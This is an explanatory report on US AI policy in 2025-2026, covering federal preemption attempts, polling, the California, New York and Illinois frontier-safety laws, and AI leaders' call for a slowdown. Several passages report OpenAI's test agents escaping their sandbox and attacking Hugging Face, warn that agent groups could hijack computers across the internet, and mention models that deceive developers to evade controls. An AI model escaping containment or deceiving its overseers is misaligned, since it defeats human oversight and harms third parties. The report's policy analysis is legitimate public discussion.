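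Despite the order, states were increasingly regulating AI six months later, Fortune reported, with laws on children's use of chatbots, employers' use of AI and preventing catastrophes. Lawmakers had given up some broader plans, such as holding developers responsible for biased systems, but Fortune attributed this to governors who thought the plans were too hard on the industry. New York and Illinois were among the states that later adopted or strengthened safety laws.

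In Congress, supporters of preemption began offering federal rules in exchange. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

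House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups opposed it too. One safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 40 organisations had already urged Trahan to refuse any deal that touched state laws. The campaign group that organised them, the Tech Oversight Project (2026), also polled Obernolte's district. It found that 56 percent opposed his efforts to weaken California's law on catastrophic risk, and 43 percent said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who supported weakening it. People often tell pollsters that an issue would change their vote when it would not, so 43 percent is probably much too high.

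In September 2026, Senators Cruz, John Thune (the majority leader) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws. In return, it would legally require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophe, and let the government block the release of an unsafe model, subject to appeal in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

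| Attempt | Limit on state laws | Federal rules in return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| House ban, May 2025 | Ten years, nearly all AI laws | None | Senate removed it |
| Cruz–Blackburn version, June 2025 | Five years, with exemptions | None | Collapsed before a vote |
| Defence bill, November 2025 | No final text | None published | Congress left it out |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Three years, laws on AI development | Audits twice a year | Not enacted |
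| Senate talks, September 2026 | Scope not published | Duty of care, power to block models | Not enacted |

By September 2026, a Republican committee chairman was discussing preemption in exchange for federal powers stronger than those in any state safety law. Public opinion may have increased the concessions required, but so would the need for at least seven Democratic votes. New AI models with dangerous hacking skills had also appeared since the first preemption attempt.

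### Why Congress kept failing

If public opinion had been the main cause of these defeats, Congress should also have passed the federal rules that voters wanted, since a larger majority wanted those rules than opposed preemption. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that 65 percent of adults thought government had done too little to regulate AI, based on a probability sample of 1,330 surveyed in February and March 2026. Congress did not act on that view. The bias towards the status quo that Gilens and Page described explains why both preemption and federal regulation failed. It is easiest to get Congress to change nothing, and on preemption that happened to be what the majority wanted.

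The public opposed a ban on state AI laws, but not because it favored state regulation in principle. In the Annenberg survey, 52 percent said the federal government should take the lead on regulating AI, 15 percent chose the states and 33 percent were unsure. Even among Republicans, only 15 percent chose the states. These views are compatible with opposing a ban, because people may want Washington to lead and still want their state to act while Washington does nothing.

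The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Half would let states regulate AI until Congress passes a law, 20 percent would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and 16 percent would bar states from regulating AI. The institute, which favours safety rules, emphasises that 70 percent wanted states to keep some authority. An AI company could instead combine the first and third groups and say that 66 percent would accept federal control, either now or once Congress has acted.

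The largest survey on the subject is similarly ambiguous, because it asked about federal rules and not about the states' right to make their own. It measures demand for regulation but not opposition to preemption. The 50-state study, which Stanford HAI uses in the AI Index, surveyed nearly 21,000 people online between April and June 2025, while Congress was debating the first ban, according to Northeastern University's *Half of US adults now use AI*. Nationally, 41 percent feared too little federal regulation and 27 percent too much, with about a third unsure. The parties differed little, with 45 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans fearing too little.

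Stanford HAI also breaks the answers down by state, which allows a rough test of whether senators followed their voters. Missouri, Hawley's state, had the widest gap of those charted, with 48 percent fearing too little regulation and 20 percent too much. Blackburn's Tennessee had one of the narrowest, 37 to 31. The average state had about 420 respondents, which gives each figure a margin of error of about five points, so Tennesseans may have been evenly divided. Tennessee's musicians and the campaign for children's online safety explain why Blackburn led the revolt better than the state's general opinion on AI does.

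Federalism mattered more because of state officials than because of voters. Governors and attorneys general had laws to defend, money to lose and direct access to their senators. Many were Republicans, so Republican senators could not dismiss them as opponents. Their opposition best explains why the first ban became so politically damaging to support. Child safety then gave Blackburn a reason to reject even the compromise. The voters who contributed were mainly listeners of Bannon's podcast and similar groups. Politicians tend to judge public opinion by the people who contact them, as Broockman and Skovron found, and in June 2025 those people included many angry conservatives.

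Party conflict became more important after Trump took a side. In the Echelon survey of May 2025, Republicans opposed the ban by 19 points. In the Demand Progress survey that November, they favoured letting states make their own laws by only 6 points, 47 to 41. In the same survey, 57 percent of Democrats wanted states to have this power, and after the pollster told them that Trump and some Republicans were proposing the bill, 71 percent wanted their leaders to oppose it. The questions differ, so wording may explain part of each change, but both changes fit Zaller's view that voters divide when party leaders do. Half of the Democrats also said they would be more likely to back a primary challenger to a member of Congress who supported the bill, which gave Democratic senators a reason to be careful about providing the sixtieth vote.

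### Control over new models without a new law

While preemption stalled in Congress, the administration gained considerable influence over the release of new AI models. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit flaws in widely used software, only to vetted organisations working on cyber defence. In June Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

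On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a de facto licensing system (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

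The president could act because Congress had already given him the power. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for sending sensitive technology abroad, and exempts its decisions from much of the usual court review. A company that offers a model over the internet has customers in many countries, so an export restriction can affect its whole business. The Senate did not have to vote, and the government had to deal with only a few companies. A company that loses sales every day its model is offline will usually negotiate before it sues, whereas a state can keep enforcing a challenged law until a judge blocks it.

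Executive action succeeded in controlling AI models but did not override state laws. The December order tried to preempt those laws, but states continued to legislate. The June order and the export controls put pressure on companies and left state laws alone. The administration had opposed state rules as a burden on the industry, but its own intervention was the most forceful of the year.

Voters seem to want a more formal version of this kind of control. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 65 percent preferred required government review of the most capable models and 22 percent preferred voluntary review. The interviews took place on 10 and 11 June, immediately before the action against Anthropic, so the result was not a reaction to it. Support for required review was lower among respondents aged 18 to 34, at 50 percent.

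The arrangement is also easy to undo. A president can revoke an executive order in a day, and the Commerce Department can lift an export restriction as quickly as it imposed one. Because the framework is secret, neither voters nor Congress can tell how strictly officials apply it, or whether they still do.

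## Safety laws in California, New York and Illinois

Congress did not override state AI laws, so states remained free to regulate catastrophic risk from the most advanced models. California, New York and Illinois did so between September 2025 and July 2026. Their laws are milder than a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 even though most polls had found that voters supported it.

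### The bill Newsom vetoed

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote Senate Bill (SB) 1047 to regulate AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. No known model had cost that much when the legislature debated the bill, according to The American Prospect. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, test their models for dangerous abilities, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down any model they controlled. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models and placed duties on companies that rent out computing power.

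Liability was the most disputed part of the bill. The attorney general could have sued a developer if its model caused catastrophic harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and the developer had either ignored its own safety plan or written one that fell short of the industry's best practice.

AI researchers disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind today's models, backed it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs Stanford HAI, thought it would stifle innovation. Many critics feared the bill would harm open models, which anyone can download and change, because a developer cannot shut down a copy on someone else's computer. Wiener responded by limiting the main duties to models the developer controls.

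OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, as did the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which both hired lobbyists with ties to Newsom. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then wrote that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs". Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, endorsed the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts. Congress had not passed a comparable law by December 2026.

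The politicians who disagreed were mostly Democrats. An early version of the bill passed the California Senate by 32 votes to 1, but eight California Democrats in Congress then asked Newsom to veto it, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. The American Prospect calculated that three of the eight, who represented parts of Silicon Valley, had received $4.2 million over their careers from technology companies, investors and their employees. The donations may not have decided their position, since representatives from Silicon Valley would hear from its companies anyway.

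Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. Yet exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to the largest models. Unlike SB 1047, it has no liability for catastrophic harm, no shutdown duty and no new board, and those three provisions probably mattered more to the veto than the size of the models.

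### Rival polls on one bill

Newsom could have found a poll to support either signing or vetoing SB 1047. The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) covers 1,000 Californians who answered online in July. Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) covers 1,005 likely voters questioned in August for the California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that opposed the bill. In September the institute ran another poll with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. They wrote the questions together, and the institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the answers of 1,018 likely voters.

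| Poll | Description of the bill in the question | Arguments in the question | Support (%) | Oppose (%) | Unsure or neutral (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | Safety tests, and liability for catastrophic harm if developers "did not take appropriate precautions" | Both sides, supporters first | 59 | 20 | 22 |
| Chamber, August | A new agency to decide how companies may develop models, and fines for "small startup companies" | Opponents only | 28 | 46 | 26 |
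| AIPI and Ball, September | Safety protocols, audits, a state board and lawsuits by the attorney general | Both sides, opponents first | 62 | 25 | 13 |
| AIPI and Ball, later question | None, but a list of well-known supporters and critics | Both sides | 48 | 33 | 19 |

Supporters led by 37 points in the joint poll (62% to 25%), while opponents led by 18 in the Chamber's (46% to 28%). Sampling error could account for about seven points of this 55-point difference. The polls took place within five weeks of each other, so a real change of opinion that large is very unlikely.

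The Chamber's question was misleading about who would pay. Respondents read that small start-ups could owe "tens of millions of dollars" for failing to obey "state bureaucrats". Fines under SB 1047 could have exceeded $10 million, but only for developers that had spent more than $100 million to train a model. The previous question had told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. Wiener said the poll "describes a made-up bill no one is authoring". The Chamber replied that its wording came from the bill.

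The institute's July question was fairer than the Chamber's but not neutral. Few people would defend a developer that had failed to take "appropriate precautions", and respondents read about cyberattacks and biological weapons before red tape. The joint poll by Ball and the institute corrected both problems by leaving out the phrase about precautions and putting the opponents' arguments first, and support was still 62 percent. This suggests that the Chamber's wording distorted the result much more than the institute's did.

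Support for SB 1047 was weaker when respondents learned who was on each side. The listed supporters included Hinton, Bengio, Musk and a large trade union, and the critics included Pelosi, the mayor of San Francisco and many start-ups. The lead fell from 37 points (62 to 25) to 15 (48 to 33). Zaller would expect this, because people without settled opinions take cues from public figures they recognise. If the bill had gone to a statewide vote after months of advertising, the second result might have been a better guide to the outcome.

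The closest thing to a neutral poll came a year later and did not mention SB 1047. For the *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025), YouGov questioned 1,601 adults in the summer of 2025. Seventy-seven percent agreed that government should make AI companies run safety tests on their strongest models and explain in detail how they would prevent harm. Respondents were asked only whether they agreed with a one-sided statement, so support would probably be lower after a debate. Privacy worried more people than catastrophe did, with 72 percent listing it among their greatest concerns, compared with 56 percent for losing control of AI and 38 percent for its use in making chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

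Voters also disagreed about who should act. In the Chamber's poll, 51 percent thought the federal government was best placed to make AI policy and 25 percent chose the states. In the joint poll, 47 percent said California should take the lead "if Congress remains inactive", while 34 percent wanted only federal rules.

### What the three laws require

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, for advice on new rules. Their final report of June 2025 recommended transparency, protection for whistleblowers and independent checks on developers. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that these ideas mostly matched the bill Newsom had vetoed, except that the group hardly discussed liability.

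Wiener built SB 53 on the report. The law applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents to which the model contributes by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

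New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 use nearly the same definitions and thresholds.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Full duties apply to | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes, in more detail | Yes |
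| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If people are in imminent danger | Report within 24 hours | Report within 24 hours | Notify law enforcement |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforced by | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | Attorney general |

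The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company with full duties, while fines under the EU's AI Act can reach 3 percent of revenue. The laws rely more on publicity and the risk of lawsuits. Transformer pointed out that a published plan could later help a court decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

The auditors in Illinois will check whether a company complies with the law, including whether it follows its own plan. Their audits will give the state evidence it would otherwise get only from a whistleblower or an incident report, but a company with a weak plan could still pass.

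The threshold of 10²⁶ operations may also work less well over time. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reported only a handful of models above it in 2026 and cited a forecast of more than 200 by 2030. But the threshold measures the computing power that went into a model, not what the model can do, so if developers learn to train dangerous models with less, the laws will not cover them.

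### What the sponsors gave up

California legislators weakened SB 53 in the weeks before they passed it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes they had made by 5 September "to address opposition concerns". They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections, and counted some kinds of incident only if they caused actual harm.

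The committee did not record which opponent asked for which change. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, and two other business groups opposed it outright. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also attributed the weakening to tech industry lobbying. On 11 August OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the amendments, and was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED. The Assembly then passed SB 53 by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

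New York's legislature had passed a much stronger version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. It banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. That version no longer included independent audits or whistleblower protections. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Assembly Member Alex Bores, a sponsor, thought existing labour law covered most or all of the whistleblower section.

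Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed to replace nearly the whole text with California's. In the bargaining that followed, the sponsors got back the 72-hour deadline and won a new oversight office but lost the release ban and the high fines, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Hochul objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That objection might justify clearer wording, but it does not explain why the fines were cut to a tenth.

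The provisions that disappeared had more public support than one that survived. In the AI Policy Institute's July 2024 poll, 73 percent supported an emergency shutdown requirement, 70 percent supported liability for catastrophic harm, and 53 percent supported a new state regulator. None of the three laws contains the shutdown requirement or the liability rule, but New York has a new regulator. People tend to say yes to short descriptions of safety measures, so the percentages are probably too high, but their order is still informative.

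Illinois brought audits back with SB 315. The bill passed in May 2026 by 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to AnIntent (2026), which cites NBC News. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Da Costa reported in *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* that OpenAI supported the bill while industry trade groups opposed it. Particle News also lists Anthropic as a supporter.

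OpenAI supported audits in Illinois ten months after it had asked California for an easier way to comply, possibly for several reasons. The audits do not start until 2028, and much of the rest of the law repeats what California already required, so the extra cost was modest. Similar state laws are also easier for a company to comply with than three different ones. OpenAI may have preferred to help shape state laws after Congress had twice failed to block them.

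### Why these laws passed

Public support cannot explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, because Californians seem to have favoured safety rules in both years. That support made it politically safe for legislators to vote for the bills but did not force him to sign them. Ball, who by then had also worked as a White House adviser on AI, doubted that SB 53 met the public's main concerns. He told Transformer that compulsory disclosures about biological risk would not make the average American trust AI companies much more.

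Company positions changed much more than public opinion between the two bills. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and major investors campaigned openly for a veto. In 2025 one leading developer endorsed the bill, and most of the others lobbied Wiener's office privately. In New York, Hochul brought the law closer to a text that companies were already preparing to follow. At least two frontier developers supported the Illinois law. The three laws fit the prediction from Gilens and Page's work that a safety rule is easier to pass when the industry is divided.

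However, companies accepted regulation only after lawmakers had made most of the concessions. SB 53 mainly turns promises that the largest developers had already made into legal duties, as the California legislature acknowledged in the text of the law. A company that already publishes its safety plan loses little from a rule requiring one and may gain if a less careful competitor has to do the same.

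The experts' report gave Newsom a reason to sign a second bill by the same senator without appearing to reverse himself. Li's membership in the group also helped, since she had been one of the first bill's most prominent critics. But legislators removed the audits even though the report supported independent assessment, so expert advice seems to have mattered most where companies did not object.

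Outside events probably mattered less for the first two laws, since no major AI accident preceded SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Illinois voted a month after Anthropic restricted a model because of its hacking skills. That may have helped the Illinois bill, though legislators were mainly adapting a text that two other states had already passed. The lack of federal rules was a more constant influence. Hochul presented the RAISE Act as necessary because the federal government would not act, and she signed it eight days after Trump's order against state AI laws.

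### Enforcement, lawsuits and exposure to federal action

The first alleged breach of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without following its own safety framework. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute exposes a weakness in the law. The state must judge a company against a plan the company wrote itself, so vague wording may protect the company.

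SB 53 faced a more serious challenge in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law did not require OpenAI to report this to the state, since nobody was hurt and the damage was not catastrophic. The law does cover some cases without injuries, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but it excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED considered this exclusion to apply to OpenAI's test. A lawyer might disagree, because the test measured hacking skill, not deception.

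The September 2025 concessions may have contributed to this gap, because legislators limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm, though the earlier wording might not have covered the attack. New York and Illinois closely follow California's definitions, so their laws probably would not have led to a report either, despite their shorter deadlines.

Wiener told KQED in July that SB 53 was still strong. By September he was calling its failure to cover the attack a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI asked California to amend the law "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*), though it had opposed the law a year earlier (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company facing public anger has good reason to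 ask for rules, so the amendments OpenAI accepts will be better evidence of its position than the request.

California sued OpenAI over the attack in November 2026 under older laws, so its most important action against a frontier developer did not need SB 53, the law it had written for such developers. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because the unfair competition statute lets the state sue over breaches of other laws.

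Companies' best-known court challenge so far targets a California law other than SB 53. xAI sued in December 2025 to block a law that requires developers to disclose their training data, arguing that it destroys trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). That argument would be weaker against SB 53, which lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. New York limited its law to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. MultiState thinks this could help against a claim that New York is regulating trade between other states, which the Constitution restricts.

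New York's amendments weakened the RAISE Act before it took effect, but a new state office can write further reporting rules without a vote in the legislature. By January 2027, and every year after that, a California state department must recommend whether to change the law's definitions of the models and companies it covers. Neither power guarantees stricter rules, but both give officials a way to update the laws without replacing them.

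Because the three laws are similar, they are cheaper to comply with, which gives the largest developers less reason to seek repeal. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so developers cannot realistically avoid the rules by leaving. But the similarity also lets Congress override all three laws with one clause, as the Great American AI Act's proposed three-year freeze on state laws about AI development would have done.

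## AI company leaders' call for a slowdown in September 2026

The laws in California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk, but none limits how fast developers may make their models more capable. In September 2026 the heads of several of these companies called for such a limit. Polls over the next three weeks found that most Americans also wanted slower development, but most had wanted it before the leaders' call, and about three quarters had little or no trust in AI company leaders.

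### From the Hugging Face attack to Amodei's essay

Some AI company leaders had talked about slowing down before September 2026. Anthropic raised the idea in early June, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in late July that developers might have to slow voluntarily so that society could catch up, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Also in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. In August, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help pace the automation of AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, as the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

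The subject reached a much wider audience on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model is trained on vast quantities of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had thought more cautious. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

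Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who all run competing companies, endorsed it within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, described a surge of public and congressional outrage that week and said Coxon's resignation had started it.

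### What the leaders proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their more capable successors. Amodei thought this had sped up progress since the summer and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could hijack computers to take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

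Amodei had not supported earlier calls for a pause. He argued that models in 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one might behave, and he compared studying them to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. By 2026 models could deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could study such behavior. He believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

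His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. They would check its safety practices and report incidents, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. This needs government help, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.
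3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible, a shared system for testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

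Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Neither company proposed stopping development. Altman said that progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be, because safety measures take time and money. A few days before the essay, OpenAI had published its own position, which supported mandatory national safety requirements, including common tests, independent assessment and incident reports, as well as international rules on when development should slow or stop. Altman added that companies did not need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition law before acting on safety.

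Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, went further and asked for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. She also wanted the United States to stop selling its most advanced chips to China.

### Objections, and the companies' own interests

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposed a coordinated slowdown, and some other technology leaders rejected the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for an end to open models and for concentrating "enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic".

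Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) made a more careful version of this argument. Karpf, a scholar who studies technology companies' manifestos, agreed that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely and that regulation can change companies' incentives. He objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and particularly to giving Amodei so much influence over the result. Anthropic was winning the race, had just finished two profitable quarters and was preparing to go public.

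A coordinated slowdown could help the company in front. If one company is three months ahead of a rival and both then develop at half speed, the rival needs six months instead of three to reach the point where the leader was. The leader therefore has longer to sell a product that nobody can match. Amodei's essay gave critics some support by arguing that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Musk's endorsement was not fully independent, because Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres.

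Self-interest does not explain everything the companies did, however. OpenAI backed the plan even though, by Karpf's account, it was behind Anthropic. Heck wanted a law that would let the government block Anthropic's own models, and the Commerce Department had already made the company withdraw two of them in June. Embedded evaluators could also report embarrassing findings while Anthropic was courting investors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its draft share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning is weaker evidence of sincerity, because companies have legal reasons to list every risk in a prospectus.

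Whether the leaders are sincere matters less than who checks them. A rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still reduce the risk. Karpf's objection is strongest against the parts of the plan that companies would run among themselves, and weakest against tests by a government that can refuse approval.

Other critics thought the call too mild. Coxon objected to both companies racing towards self-improving AI at all, an objection that slowing down would not resolve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was frustrated that Amodei asserted without argument that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs.

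### Trump's response

President Trump rejected the call the next day, 13 September, when he told reporters that "very negative forces" were to blame for raising fears of things that "won't happen". He said the government "could put guardrails" in place, but that he wanted to keep America's lead because "whoever wins AI wins". On 14 September he called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a hoax, the Associated Press reported.

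Two weeks later Trump brought the companies to the White House. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It called for four layers of control, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump described it as "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as voluntary, and the accord left any legal duties to possible future laws or regulations. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

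Zuckerberg had opposed a slowdown, but his company was able to sign the accord because the accord did not set a pace. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage.

In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). In about two months, Trump went from dismissing the risk to acknowledging some of it, but he opposed binding rules that might slow American companies throughout.

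### What Americans told pollsters

Two large polls followed the call. In one, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Eighty-six percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that in the same poll, 81 percent thought safety was more important than staying at the forefront of AI innovation, and 14 percent chose innovation.

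Quinnipiac also asked what American AI companies should do about the pace of development. Thirty percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published on 18 September, similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel between 24 and 28 September, just before the accord (margin of error 2.9 points). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. About eight in ten thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about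 as many wanted it to protect workers.

The same survey found much less support for Trump's main argument. Slightly fewer than half of adults rated competition with China as highly important, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), and 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Twenty-three percent trusted Democrats more than Republicans on AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither party.

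### Whether the leaders changed anyone's mind

A poll taken only after the company leaders' warnings cannot show what people thought before them, so these results cannot establish that the public had listened to the leaders. Press reports in the week after Amodei's essay suggested that it had. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, wrote that a Politico poll showed that most Americans believed the warnings. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk.

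Earlier polls on similar questions produced nearly the same answers. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55 percent of adults in Quinnipiac's March poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 53 percent in the September poll. In July, 63 percent told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. A December 2025 Fox News survey, described in Balara's *Fox News Poll* (2025), asked registered voters to choose between careful development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.

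| Question | Before the call (%) | After the call (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55 (Quinnipiac, March 2026) | 53 (Quinnipiac, September 2026) |
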